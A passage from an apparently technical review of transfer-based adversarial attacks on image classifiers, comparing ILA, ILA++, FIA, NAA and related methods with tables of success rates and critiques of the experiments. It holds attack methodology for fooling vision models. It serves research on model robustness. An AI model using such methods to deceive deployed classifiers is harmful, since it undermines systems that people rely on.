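| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 43.11% | 77.49% | 79.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 59.86% | 91.24% | 91.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 70.73% | 96.94% | 97.22% |
| ImageNet | 0.03 | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 41.06% | 79.68% | 81.59% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 55.34% | 94.89% | 95.08% |

ILA++ outperforms ILA in every row, by 0.2 to 4.0 points. With an ℓ2 limit on the whole image instead of a limit on each pixel value, it gains about two points over ILA on both datasets. It also outperforms ILA when MI-FGSM, PGD or TAP supplies the steps.

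Using the extra points adds almost no computing time. Making 100 adversarial images on VGG-19 took 2.340 seconds on a GPU with ILA++ and 2.336 with ILA. Both methods worked best at the same layer, so the attacker doesn't need a new rule for choosing it. ILA++ beat ILA at almost every layer that Li and colleagues tried, and even the worst layer gave better transfer than I-FGSM alone. In the original ILA experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, a badly chosen layer could make transfer worse.

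Li and colleagues also found that, on ResNet-50, the new guide produced a longer hidden-layer perturbation than ILA and a slightly lower loss on the source model. They attribute the better transfer to the longer perturbation.

Guo and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with the same source model and the same ten victim architectures, using 5,000 images that all the victims classified correctly. They also tried two more kinds of regression. Support vector regression (SVR) fits small weights to predict each loss to within a fixed tolerance. ElasticNet adds a second penalty to ridge regression, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

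| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.70% | 27.46% | 48.35% |
| ILA | 27.32% | 60.02% | 87.45% |
| Ridge (ILA++) | 30.59% | 63.38% | 88.57% |
| SVR | 31.59% | 64.01% | 88.65% |
| ElasticNet | 21.05% | 50.07% | 80.76% |

Most of the improvement over I-FGSM comes from ILA. At ε = 8/255, ILA raises the average by 32.6 points and ridge regression adds another 3.4. ILA accounts for 83% of the total gain at the smallest budget, 91% at the middle one and 97% at the largest.

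The gain is smaller at 16/255 partly because ILA already fools the victims 87% of the time there, which leaves less room for improvement. At 8/255 the gain is small but consistent, with ridge regression beating ILA on all ten victims by 2.4 to 4.0 points.

### Is it the regression, or just the sum?

The settings in the 2022 paper raise a doubt about where those few points come from. Guo and colleagues set λ to 10¹⁰ for ridge regression, and they report that the hidden-layer perturbations I-FGSM produces at ε = 8/255 have an average length of about 1,900. If the ten recorded perturbations are no longer than that, HHᵀ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 3.7 × 10⁷, and λ is about 270 times that limit. The ridge guide then points in almost the same direction as the loss-weighted sum Hᵀr.

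The SVR guide is probably simpler still. In its usual form, SVR minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σₜ max(0, |w·dₜ − lₜ| − e),

where e is the tolerance and C sets how much the errors count. Guo and colleagues set C to 10⁻¹⁰. With so small a value, w stays close to zero, every prediction falls short of its loss, and the error at step t is lₜ − w·dₜ − e. The gradient of this error with respect to w is −dₜ, whatever the loss was. Setting the whole gradient to zero gives

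w = C · (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₚ),

a plain sum in which every step has the same weight. In the two-unit example it would be (5, 4).

If this reasoning is right, ridge weights the steps by their losses, while SVR ignores the losses. SVR did slightly better on average at all three budgets, and at 8/255 it did better on every victim. Ridge did better, by 72.16% to 71.60%, when ten runs of LinBP supplied the steps. The gap was small in both cases, so most of the benefit of ILA++ over ILA probably comes from adding up several steps, and little of it from predicting the loss. Neither paper explicitly compares an unweighted sum with ILA++, so this is an inference from the formulas and the published settings.

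### Why sparse weights do worse

ElasticNet is the clear loser among the three regressions. At every budget it transfers better than I-FGSM but worse than ILA, which does no fitting at all. Guo and colleagues strengthened the penalty on absolute values, whose weight they call λ₁, to see whether sparsity was to blame. At ε = 8/255 the average success rate fell steadily:

| λ₁ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
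|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten victims | 50.07% | 46.45% | 36.40% | 31.97% |

Their explanation is that a sparse w restricts the directions in which the attack can push the hidden layer. If a unit has a weight of zero, changing its activation does not increase the refinement stage's objective. This weakens the attack on both the source model and the victims. At ε = 4/255, the success rate on the source model, ResNet-50, dropped from 99.90% at the weakest penalty to 92.92% at the strongest.

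A second reason is probably that the ridge and SVR guides combine perturbations that the baseline attack produced, so some change to the pixels is known to move the layer in roughly that way. A sparse guide need not resemble any of the recorded steps. It consists of a large change in a few units, while almost any change to the pixels moves thousands of units together.

As λ₁ approaches zero, ElasticNet becomes ridge regression and should match its results. Guo and colleagues stopped at 0.05 because their software could not solve the problem accurately at smaller values.

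### Guides from gradients

A regression weight estimates how much the loss rises for each unit of movement in one part of the hidden layer. The attacker can also compute this rate directly with one backward pass through c, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden layer. This gradient describes the layer at a single point rather than along the path of an attack. Several later methods build their guides from such gradients.

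*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduced FIA, which treats the gradient of the source model's output with respect to each hidden unit as that unit's importance. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that FIA averages such gradients to get its importance weights. Call the list of weights Δ. As *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning* (2023) sets it out, FIA then searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

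Δ·φ(x′).

Because Δ and φ(x) are both fixed, this is the same as maximising d·(−Δ). FIA is therefore a projection attack like ILAP, but it uses −Δ as its guide and doesn't need a baseline attack to provide it. The refinement lowers the activations of units that support the prediction and raises those of units that count against it.

FIA is based on the idea that different networks rely on many of the same features of the object, so an attack should concentrate on those. The 2021 paper says existing attacks distort features indiscriminately. This criticism applies more to TAP, which rewards distance in any direction, than to ILA, whose guide already favours the units that a successful attack moved.

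NAA, the neuron attribution-based attack of 2022, belongs to the same family. According to the survey, it improves on FIA by estimating each unit's importance more accurately.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared these guides in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They used each of ten models in turn as the source and attacked the other nine, with 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 8/255. The table gives the average accuracy after attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The accuracies are high because the ten models include vision transformers and other recent designs, which are harder to fool with images made using an older network.

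| Attack | All ten source models | ResNet-50 as source | ConvNeXt-B as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.58% | 87.79% | 88.32% |
| ILA | 82.10% | 74.76% | 84.13% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 71.80% | 83.12% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 68.48% | 80.35% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 70.34% | 63.93% |

ILA++ beat ILA with all ten source models, and the average margin of 2.3 points is consistent with the earlier tests. Three of the benchmark's four authors had also created ILA++, but in their results FIA matched it on average and NAA did much better.

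But NAA's lead depends on the source model. With ResNet-50, the source in nearly all the earlier ImageNet work on ILA++, NAA beats ILA++ by only 1.5 points, and FIA beats both. With ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, NAA beats ILA++ by 19 points. These results use plain I-FGSM steps, and the ranking changes when the attacker updates the pixels with a stronger method.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, compared ILA++ and NAA again with ResNet-50 as the source model, on 13 ImageNet victim models. This time ILA++ was slightly better, with an average success rate of 46.99% to NAA's 46.36%. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 as the source, at 58.94% to 54.10%.

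### Are all of these the same direction?

The perturbation-decay paper also argues that the guides are more alike than their derivations suggest. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden layer, measured at the clean image. For small changes, the rise in loss during the baseline attack is roughly g·v, where v is ILA's guide. Li and colleagues conclude that v is approximately a multiple of g, and that refining along v therefore amounts to using the clean image's gradient at every step instead of updating it. They say the same of ILA++ and NAA, apart from the random noise or augmentation that these methods add.

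The approximation supports a weaker conclusion than this, because it fixes only the dot product of g and v, and a guide can have a given dot product with g while pointing largely in another direction. There is also reason to expect v and g to differ, since the baseline attack can change the hidden layer only by changing pixels. This means that v reflects both which movements φ makes easy and which ones raise the loss, while the gradient g reflects only the latter. The argument helps explain why such different recipes perform so similarly on ResNet-50. But if the guides were nearly parallel, the 19-point gap on ConvNeXt-B would be hard to explain, unless the noise and augmentation are responsible for it.

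The same paper doubts that finding better guides is the right goal. The refined perturbation drifts away from whatever guide the attacker chooses, and according to the paper, the successors to ILA had mostly improved the guide without addressing this drift.

### Where to measure the gradient

Later work also uses a gradient-based guide, but papers differ in which image they measure it on. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), which deals with targeted attacks, measures part of its guide on an adversarial image that a baseline attack has already made. It takes the gradient of the target class's score at the hidden layer, sums this over randomly masked copies of the image to cancel out features peculiar to the source model, and smooths the result, because the regions that matter to a network tend to cluster. It computes similar weights for the original class and combines the two sets, so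 that refinement moves towards the target class and away from the original one. It also averages along the path of the refinement stage, much as ILA++ did along the path of the baseline attack.

*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) builds its guide from many adversarial images. Two face recognition models may rely on different parts of a face, so a guide based on the features the source model relies on most could miss those the victim model uses. The method generates a series of altered faces, each designed to shift the source model's attention to other features, and aggregates the importance weights from all of them. The combined guide covers more of the face than the weights from any single image.

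*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025), which cites ILA as an inspiration, attacks detectors that try to tell generated images from real ones. It computes the gradient of the loss at the hidden layer once, on the clean image, and uses it as fixed weights for the whole attack. It does this because, according to the paper, weights recomputed at each step depend more and more on the source model.

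That reason is also relevant to ILA++, since nine of its ten recorded steps come from before the end of the baseline attack, and Li and colleagues found that earlier steps of I-FGSM make better guides than much later ones. It doesn't settle whether the clean image is the best choice. The three recent methods attack different kinds of victim with different goals, so we can't use their results to rank the choices of image.

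## Why does a hidden-layer push transfer better?

Compared with the baseline attack, the refinement stage makes d longer, turns it in a somewhat different direction and follows a different gradient at each step. Researchers have proposed an explanation based on each difference. Most of the evidence comes from comparing whole attacks, in which all three vary together, so the few experiments that change only one are the most informative.

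### How much does the length of d matter?

Guo and colleagues measured the average length of d for I-FGSM and for refinement with each of their three regressions. Attacks with a longer d fooled the victim models more often. The same pattern appeared when they varied the regularisation strength in ridge regression and SVR, although length and success changed only over a limited range of settings. This is a correlation and doesn't isolate the effect of length, because each new setting produces a new guide, which also changes the direction of d.

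In the paper on perturbation decay, Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length. They used two VGG-19 networks with the same φ, one as the source model and the other as the victim, and measured both networks' loss for hidden-layer perturbations of various lengths and directions. For a fixed direction, a longer perturbation raised the loss on both. But the shared φ makes this a favourable case, because a real victim has its own early layers. An attacker also can't necessarily produce every such perturbation by changing pixels within the budget.

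Guo and colleagues also tried removing the reward for length from the refinement stage. Instead of maximising d·w, where w is the regression guide, they maximised

(d/‖d‖)·w.

This score depends only on the angle between d and w. If w = (2, 1), the perturbations (2, 1) and (4, 2) score the same, whereas under the ordinary objective (4, 2) scores twice as high. The table gives average success rates on the ten ImageNet victims, with ResNet-50 as the source model.

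| Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.70% | 27.46% | 48.35% |
| Ridge, length rewarded | 30.59% | 63.38% | 88.57% |
| Ridge, length not rewarded | 14.38% | 25.66% | 31.48% |
| SVR, length not rewarded | 14.68% | 25.20% | 30.48% |

At 8/255, ridge regression loses 37.7 points when length is ignored and ends up slightly below plain I-FGSM. The attack still works on the source model, which the images fool 99.94% of the time. The loss grows with the budget, from 16 points at 4/255 to 57 at 16/255, as one would expect if d becomes longer under the ordinary objective when the budget is larger.

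The paper's running text gives lower figures than its table for ridge regression without the reward for length (11.39%, 22.63% and 29.17%). The table is probably right, because its figures at the two smaller budgets match the averages of the individual results for the ten victims. At 4/255, ridge regression without the reward beats I-FGSM by 2.7 points according to the table, but falls just short of it according to the running text. The tests with an ℓ2 limit also support the table. At the smallest ℓ2 budget, ridge regression without the reward reached 30.21%, compared with 26.16% for I-FGSM and 46.26% for ordinary ridge regression.

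This is a controlled test of the objective but a less clean test of length, because it stops rewarding a longer d without holding the length of d constant. It may also make the search worse. Once d points along w, the angle can't improve and the gradient shrinks towards zero. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it still moves pixels by a full step, and many of those moves could be close to arbitrary. The regression also changes slightly, because Guo and colleagues fitted it to perturbations scaled to length 1. That is unlikely to explain much, since the same scaling made a difference of only 0.3 points in the earlier ILA++ test on CIFAR-100.

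### What happens with a random guide?

Guo and colleagues tested whether the choice of guide matters, or only the length of the hidden-layer perturbation, by replacing the steps of I-FGSM with random noise in two ways. In one version, they added noise to the image's pixels, recorded the resulting hidden-layer perturbations and losses, and fitted the regression to those records. In the other, they added the noise directly to the hidden layer. The refinement stage still maximised d·w, which rewards length.

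| Source of the ridge guide | ResNet-50 (source), ε = 8/255 | Victims, ε = 4/255 | Victims, ε = 8/255 | Victims, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of I-FGSM | 99.96% | 30.59% | 63.38% | 88.57% |
| Noise on the pixels | 90.94% | 6.75% | 21.25% | 51.14% |
| Noise on the hidden layer | 68.44% | 4.15% | 12.26% | 34.97% |
| No refinement (I-FGSM) | 100.00% | 11.70% | 27.46% | 48.35% |

At 8/255, random guides produced perturbations with an average length of up to 2077.92, about 8% longer than I-FGSM's 1921.30. Yet they fooled the victims at most 21.25% of the time, compared with 27.46% for I-FGSM. This is the clearest evidence that length alone doesn't explain transfer. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that in a space of about 200,000 dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to disturb the prediction much.

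The result depends on the budget. At 16/255, guides from pixel noise did better than I-FGSM on average and on seven of the ten victims. They fooled MobileNet v2 76.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% for I-FGSM, but did much worse on PNASNet, with 17.7% compared with 28.9%. With a large enough budget, a large push in a poor direction can evidently compete with a smaller push in a good one, at least against some networks.

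These guides may also be less random than their name suggests, because noise on the pixels probably shifts some hidden units the same way each time. Suppose two noisy copies of an image give d = (3, 1) and d = (3, −1), with equal losses. Their sum is proportional to (6, 0), which keeps the shift common to both and cancels the rest. A guide built from several such copies therefore pushes the layer towards its typical response to a noisy image. Noise added directly to the hidden layer has no such common part, which would help explain why guides built from it do worse. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that a random hidden-layer vector need not correspond to any image.

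### The best transfer direction

Random guides show that some directions are much worse than others, but they don't say what a good one looks like. Huang and colleagues define an ideal. Take a clean image x and a large set M of different networks. Among all images within the budget, let x* be the one that changes the predictions of the most networks in M. The best transfer direction is then

(x* − x)/‖x* − x‖.

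The idea comes from earlier evidence that different networks' decision boundaries often line up, so one change can carry an image across many of them. The definition may not pick out a single direction, because many images could change the same maximum number of predictions while lying in quite different directions from x.

An attacker can't search over a large set of networks, so Huang and colleagues used an estimate. With the four CIFAR-10 networks from their main experiments, they made an image that fools several networks at once, which they call a multi-fool perturbation. They then compared the hidden-layer perturbations that this image and I-FGSM produced at each layer. The angle between the two was smaller in later layers. This suggests that I-FGSM's direction is a rough guide to what transfers in early layers and a better one in later layers.

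The fall in angle is a correlation, and part of it may be unavoidable. I-FGSM and the multi-fool attack are both designed to fool the source model. The last layer has only ten class scores, and a successful attack must lower the correct class's score relative to another. Two perturbations that do this will tend to point in similar directions in that layer, regardless of their effect on other networks. A smaller angle in the last layers is therefore weak evidence that any part of the I-FGSM perturbation transfers.

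In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues reran ILAP with the multi-fool image as the guide instead of the I-FGSM image, and changed nothing else. Transfer improved substantially at the early layers and only a little at the late ones, which matches the angles. An inaccurate guide therefore seems to account for much of ILAP's weakness at early layers.

But the multi-fool image fools the same four networks that Huang and colleagues then used to measure transfer, the source model and three victims. A guide that contains information about the victims' weaknesses should beat one that doesn't, and no attacker in the transfer setting could build such a guide. The experiment shows that a better guide gives better transfer, but it can't show that a general direction exists, because by definition that direction would also have to fool a fifth network that played no part in making the guide. This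 objection is weaker against the difference between layers, because the multi-fool guide had the same advantage at every layer.

### How straight is the path to the output?

In practice, the last layer is one of the worst places to attack, although it should be the best if the guide improves with depth. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of c, the part of the source model after the chosen layer.

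The ILAP objective scores perturbations only by their dot product with v. If v = (2, 1), for example, then (2, 1), (0, 5) and (3, −1) all score 5. In effect, the refinement stage replaces the source model's curved decision boundary with a flat one at right angles to v. How well this works depends on how curved the real boundary is in the chosen layer's feature space. Each nonlinearity between that layer and the output can bend the boundary. Later layers have fewer nonlinearities after them, so the flat approximation becomes more accurate, and at the last layer the boundary between any two classes is exactly flat.

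Huang and colleagues suggest that ILAP's simpler objective is also easier to optimise. This would fit the results on the source model, where ILAP at a late layer can do better than I-FGSM. For a few photographs, they plotted the source model's decisions in the plane containing the clean image, the I-FGSM image and the refined image. The line from the clean image to the refined one seemed to meet the decision boundary closer to a right angle than the line to the I-FGSM image did. They offer this only as a rough indication.

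Guo and colleagues give a related reason for the success of ILA++, which replaces c with a linear formula. They cite LinBP, the baseline attack that ignores some of the later nonlinearities when it computes gradients. Without any guide or refinement, LinBP fooled the ten ImageNet victims 52.74% of the time at ε = 8/255, compared with 27.46% for I-FGSM. Treating the later part of the source model as more linear than it is can therefore improve transfer on its own.

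To explain why the last layers transfer badly, Huang and colleagues introduce a "true decision boundary", defined by a majority vote of many networks. They expect it to be flatter than the source model's boundary at most layers, because voting averages out the quirks of individual networks. It can't be flatter at the last layer, where the source model's boundary is perfectly flat and the true boundary is probably curved. A flat approximation then fits the source model better than it fits other networks, so the attack transfers less well.

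This part is conjecture. Huang and colleagues did not measure the curvature of the majority vote's boundary, and it's not obvious that they could have at a hidden layer of the source model, because the other networks in the vote take pixels as input. Two images can produce nearly the same output at a late layer of the source model and still receive different votes, in which case the vote has no single boundary in that layer's space.

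Huang and colleagues did test the source model's side of the argument. They built two variants of ResNet18 with three extra linear layers before the last one. One variant has a nonlinear activation after each added layer, while the other has none, so its added layers amount to a single linear step. As they moved the attack towards the output, ILAP's transfer got worse in both variants, but less so in the one with activations. The activations also made ILAP worse at earlier layers, as the argument predicts, since they put more nonlinear steps between those layers and the output.

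Comparing the two variants is a reasonable test of the effect of nonlinearity, because they have the same number of added layers. But the evidence comes from one architecture, and changing the architecture also changes what the network learns. Huang and colleagues conclude only that extreme linearity "is associated with" poor performance.

A simpler reading of the same result starts from the last layer, where v is the change that I-FGSM made to the class scores. If I-FGSM turned a cat into a dog, v lowers the score for cat and raises the score for dog. Maximising d·v pushes the scores further in that direction, which is almost what I-FGSM was already doing, so the refined image should transfer about as well as I-FGSM's. In the preprint's test on ResNet18, refinement at the last layer did gain only about a point over I-FGSM. Huang and colleagues use a similar argument to justify their rule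 for choosing a layer. They reason that a peak in the disturbance curve means the flat boundary differs from the source model's own boundary, because otherwise I-FGSM would have found the larger perturbation by itself.

On this account, the best layer is a compromise. Choosing a later layer improves the guide and makes the flat approximation more accurate, but eventually the source model becomes too linear to resemble other networks. This explains why transfer typically rises and then falls across layers, although the factors in the explanation were chosen after Huang and colleagues had seen that pattern.

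### Gradients that drift apart

If the source and the victim had the same gradient at every step, I-FGSM would work as well on the victim as on the source. But on pairs of VGG-19 networks, Li and colleagues found that after some initial steps, the two gradients became less alike as I-FGSM went on.

For a source model with ReLU activations, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, the gradient at step j is a product of several factors:

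- how the pixels affect the hidden layer, written J for the matrix of rates at which each pixel value changes each hidden unit
- the weights of the later layers, together with masks of ones and zeros that record which later units are active
- p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest

The last of these can diverge quickly. In an example with three classes (cat, dog and frog), the source might predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for a clean picture of a cat, and the victim (0.88, 0.05, 0.07). Subtracting y = (1, 0, 0) gives (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and (−0.12, 0.05, 0.07), which are only about 5 degrees apart. After some steps, the source might predict (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) while the victim still ranks cat first, with (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). The same subtraction now gives (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05) and (−0.40, 0.10, 0.30), which are about 43 degrees apart. The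 source's gradient pushes almost entirely towards dog, although frog would be the easier mistake to induce in the victim. Further steps towards dog may widen the difference, which Li and colleagues describe as a possible vicious circle.

To test how much these differences matter, they ran I-FGSM on the source network in ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, but computed the gradient with the victim's activation masks, the victim's value of p − y, or both. Each replacement improved transfer markedly. Replacing p − y helped more in the early steps, and replacing the masks helped slightly more by the end.

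This is a controlled test of what limits I-FGSM, because each swap changes only one factor. It can't be used to attack a black box, since it needs the victim's internal values. It also covers only networks with the same architecture, where masks from one fit into the other. Li and colleagues didn't swap J because they assumed that different networks have similar early layers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much J differs between networks.

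### Is the guide a frozen gradient?

Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden layer at step j. I-FGSM follows the sign of Jᵀgⱼ, where Jᵀ maps a hidden-layer direction back to the pixels, and it recalculates both J and gⱼ at each step. ILA follows the sign of Jᵀv, recalculating J but keeping v fixed. If v points the same way as g, the hidden-layer gradient at the clean image, ILA amounts to I-FGSM with gⱼ fixed at its clean-image value, where source and victim agree most.

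Li and colleagues start from the approximation given earlier for the rise in loss during the baseline attack, which is a first-order (straight-line) Taylor expansion:

ΔL ≈ g·v.

Suppose also that the baseline attack moved the hidden layer straight along the gradient, so that v = k·g for some positive number k. Then g·v = ‖v‖²/k, which gives k ≈ ‖v‖²/ΔL and therefore

v ≈ (‖v‖²/ΔL)·g.

The paper omits the square on ‖v‖ in this expression, but the error is harmless because the length of the guide doesn't affect the refinement stage.

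The expansion fixes only the dot product of g and v, so it doesn't justify the assumption that v = k·g. If g = (2, 1), both v = (4, 2) and v = (5, 0) raise the loss by 10, but only (4, 2) is parallel to g. In general, φ also turns v away from g. Under an ℓ2 limit, a small step along the pixel gradient changes the pixels in proportion to Jᵀg, which moves the hidden layer in proportion to JJᵀg. This movement is parallel to g only if φ amplifies all the relevant pixel patterns equally.

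Extending this calculation suggests how direction and length are connected. Suppose φ amplifies one pixel pattern three times and another only once, and the loss is equally sensitive to both resulting changes, so g = (1, 1). The baseline attack then changes the two patterns in the ratio 3:1 and moves the hidden layer in the ratio 9:1. The refinement stage uses this hidden-layer change as its guide. It carries the guide back to the pixels and changes the two patterns in the ratio 27:1, concentrating on the one that φ amplifies most.

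With total pixel changes of length 1, the baseline attack produces a hidden-layer change d of length 2.86 and raises the loss by 3.16, while the refinement stage produces a longer d (3.00) but raises the loss by only 3.03. Similarly, at the layer that transferred best, ILAP on ResNet18 fooled the source model slightly less often than I-FGSM did. If other networks' early layers amplify similar patterns, the longer perturbation should carry over to them. Li and colleagues don't make this argument, and it is only approximate for real attacks, which take many steps and use the sign of the gradient.

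Evidence on when to take the guide partly supports the idea of a frozen gradient. In the ILA++ paper's CIFAR-100 tests, plain I-FGSM transferred better after more steps, but ILA worked best with a guide from about ten steps and got steadily worse with later ones. A more transferable image can therefore be a worse guide. Li and colleagues attribute this to the earlier steps overfitting the source model less, which agrees with the finding that source and victim gradients become less similar.

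However, the best results came from guides taken after about ten steps. If the gradient at the clean image were the ideal guide, the best results should have come from the first step or very near it. Either the ten steps add something useful that the initial gradient lacks, or the hidden layer's movement over several steps is a steadier estimate than its movement over one.

The direct measurements are also of a different attack, ILPD, which Li and colleagues proposed in the perturbation-decay paper. They showed that ILPD keeps the source's gradient closer to the victim's than I-FGSM does. ILA plausibly helps by keeping the two gradients aligned, but they argue this from the formula, using an approximation, and did not measure ILA's gradients.

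### Interactions between parts of the image

In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) offer a rival explanation that starts from the pixels and applies to many attacks besides ILA. They divide the altered image into regions and examine how much the changes in different regions depend on one another.

Take two regions, a and b. If the change in a alone raises the loss by 1, the change in b alone also raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 3, the regions have an interaction of 1. If both together raise the loss by 2, the interaction is 0. In general, the other regions may or may not carry their changes too. Let U(S) be the rise in loss when only the regions in the set S carry their changes. The interaction is then the average, over sets S that contain neither a nor b, of

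[U(S with a and b) − U(S with a)] − [U(S with b) − U(S)].

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a grid of 16×16 regions.

They argue that attacks which rely on large interactions transfer badly. Multi-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step ones, which would explain why I-FGSM can transfer worse than FGSM. They attribute the poor transfer to differences in which wrong class networks rank second, after the correct class. This is similar to the dog and frog example above, where the source and the victim have different easiest mistakes. A combination of changes that works only when all its parts are present may depend on the wrong class that the source model ranks second.

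Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that twelve existing methods, including ILA, FIA, LinBP and MI-FGSM, reduce these interactions. For ILA, the objective may explain at least part of the reduction. The score d·v is a weighted sum over hidden units, so it adds nothing extra for combinations of units that matter only together in c. Interactions can still arise within φ, and the effect on the actual loss is less certain than the effect on the objective.

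All twelve methods reduce interactions and improve transfer, but this is a correlation across methods, even if the reduction itself is proven. The methods could share another property, such as a weaker dependence on the source's later layers, that causes both. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with an attack that penalises interactions directly, which transferred significantly better. They also removed components of some existing methods that conflicted with reducing interactions, and this usually improved transfer further. These interventions make it likely that interactions matter. Zhang and colleagues go further and propose that reducing interactions is the essential reason the twelve methods in general improve transfer. The interventions don't establish this for ILA, because a direct penalty on interactions may also change the length of d or the alignment of gradients.

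### More general theory

Theoretical work on transfer has mostly studied properties of the loss and the networks. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes this theory as still limited. It cites bounds that relate transfer to the models' smoothness and the similarity of their gradients, and results that link transfer to flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the altered image changes slightly. It also cites work suggesting that flatness alone does not determine how well an image transfers.

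*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) splits the attacker's problem into how badly the attack does on the source models and how much worse it does on the victims. Its bound favours altered images in regions where the loss is flat for a varied set of source models, with the models chosen to limit their difference from the victims. ILA, by contrast, normally uses one source model and has no explicit preference for flat regions. For the bound to explain ILA's gain, refined images would have to lie in flatter regions than the baseline's images. One could check this by adding small random changes to both kinds of image and comparing how much the source model's loss varies.

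## How much does the gain depend on the baseline attack?

The refinement stage takes only a direction from the baseline attack, so an attacker can swap baselines without changing the rest of the method. Huang and colleagues tried six baselines on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of SENet18 after each attack, with ResNet18 as the source model and a budget of 0.015. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

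| Baseline | Baseline alone | After refinement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 31.6% | 28.4% | 3.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 33.8% | 30.6% | 3.2 |
| I-FGSM | 44.4% | 27.5% | 16.9 |
| FGSM | 63.6% | 42.6% | 21.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 85.4% | 41.7% | 43.7 |
| DeepFool | 87.4% | 43.7% | 43.7 |

For TAP, MI-FGSM and I-FGSM, the baseline results come from twenty steps of the attack, and the refined results come from ten steps followed by ten of refinement. Carlini-Wagner ran for 1,000 steps alone and 500 before refinement, and DeepFool ran for 50 steps alone and 25 before refinement.

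Refinement helps weaker baselines more. Accuracies under the baselines alone differ by up to 56 points, but after refinement they differ by only 16. A large gain can therefore mostly reflect a weak baseline, so the "after refinement" column is the better way to rank the guides. By that measure I-FGSM is the best guide here, although two other attacks transfer better without refinement.

### Momentum makes a stronger attack but a worse guide

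Without refinement, MI-FGSM beats I-FGSM in all twelve pairs of source and victim models that Huang and colleagues tested. After refinement, it loses to I-FGSM in all twelve, though only by 0.4 to 3.1 points.

A badly chosen step size for MI-FGSM can't explain this, because the main test used the best step of those tried, 0.002. In a separate trial on 1,600 images, MI-FGSM reduced SENet18's accuracy to 35.0% with that step and to 43.0% with a step of 0.008. I-FGSM reduced it to 45.6% with a step of 0.008, so most of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM depends on using the smaller step.

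Whether TAP is a better guide than I-FGSM depends on the source model. With each method at its best layer, a TAP guide beats an I-FGSM guide by 0.6 to 2.3 points on all three victims when SENet18 is the source. With the other three source models, it does slightly worse on eight of the nine source-victim pairs and ties on the last.

### How much of the gain is unused budget?

Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for a small change that causes an error, so they probably leave much of the pixel budget unused, while the refinement stage can use all of it. A small change severely weakens a finished adversarial image but doesn't make it a worse guide, because ILAP ignores the length of v. For these two attacks, the difference before and after refinement therefore reflects both the hidden-layer push and larger pixel changes.

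DeepFool also does not keep the change to each pixel within the budget, so Huang and colleagues clipped its output. The source model, ResNet18, still classified 48.7% of the clipped images correctly, apparently because clipping had removed changes needed to fool even the network under attack.

Plain I-FGSM roughly shows what an attack can do with the whole budget and no refinement. It left SENet18 with 44.4% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for refined DeepFool. Switching from DeepFool to unrefined I-FGSM would therefore have lowered accuracy by 43.0 points, compared with 43.7 points from refining DeepFool. With SENet18 as the source model, refined DeepFool images transferred slightly worse than unrefined I-FGSM images to all three victim models.

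The benefit is clearer with DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet. With DenseNet121 as the source model and ResNet18 as the victim, refinement lowered DeepFool's result from 81.6% to 30.1%, while I-FGSM alone reached 45.1%. By the same estimate, switching to I-FGSM would account for about 71% of that gain, leaving 15 points that seem to come from working at a hidden layer. The estimate is crude because I-FGSM differs from DeepFool in the direction of its changes as well as their size.

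Two controls would separate the effects properly:

- Multiply DeepFool's pixel changes by a constant until they fill the budget, then test the enlarged images on the victims without refinement. If accuracy on SENet18 fell from 87.4% to about 44%, the extra budget alone would explain the gain.
- Run the refinement stage with a limit on the total length of the pixel change, set for each image to the length that DeepFool used. Any gain that survived would have to come from a better use of the same budget.

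Huang and colleagues ran neither test. The second is stricter because enlarging a perturbation may also move it outside the region where its direction is effective.

The Carlini-Wagner results are also less precise than the others. Every percentage in that part of the results matches a whole number of images out of 96 (85.4% is 82 images and 41.7% is 40). This suggests that the test used only 96 images, in which case the sampling error on the 41.7% figure is about five points. The improvement over the Carlini-Wagner baseline is far too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between the refined Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool results could easily be.

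Unused budget can't explain the gain for FGSM, which moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of the budget in its one step. The likely explanation is simpler. For FGSM guides, the layer-selection rule picked layer 6 of ResNet18, the final linear layer, where v is just the change in the ten class scores. Ten steps of pushing the scores along v amount to an ordinary iterative attack, and the results look like one:

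| Attack on ResNet18 | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
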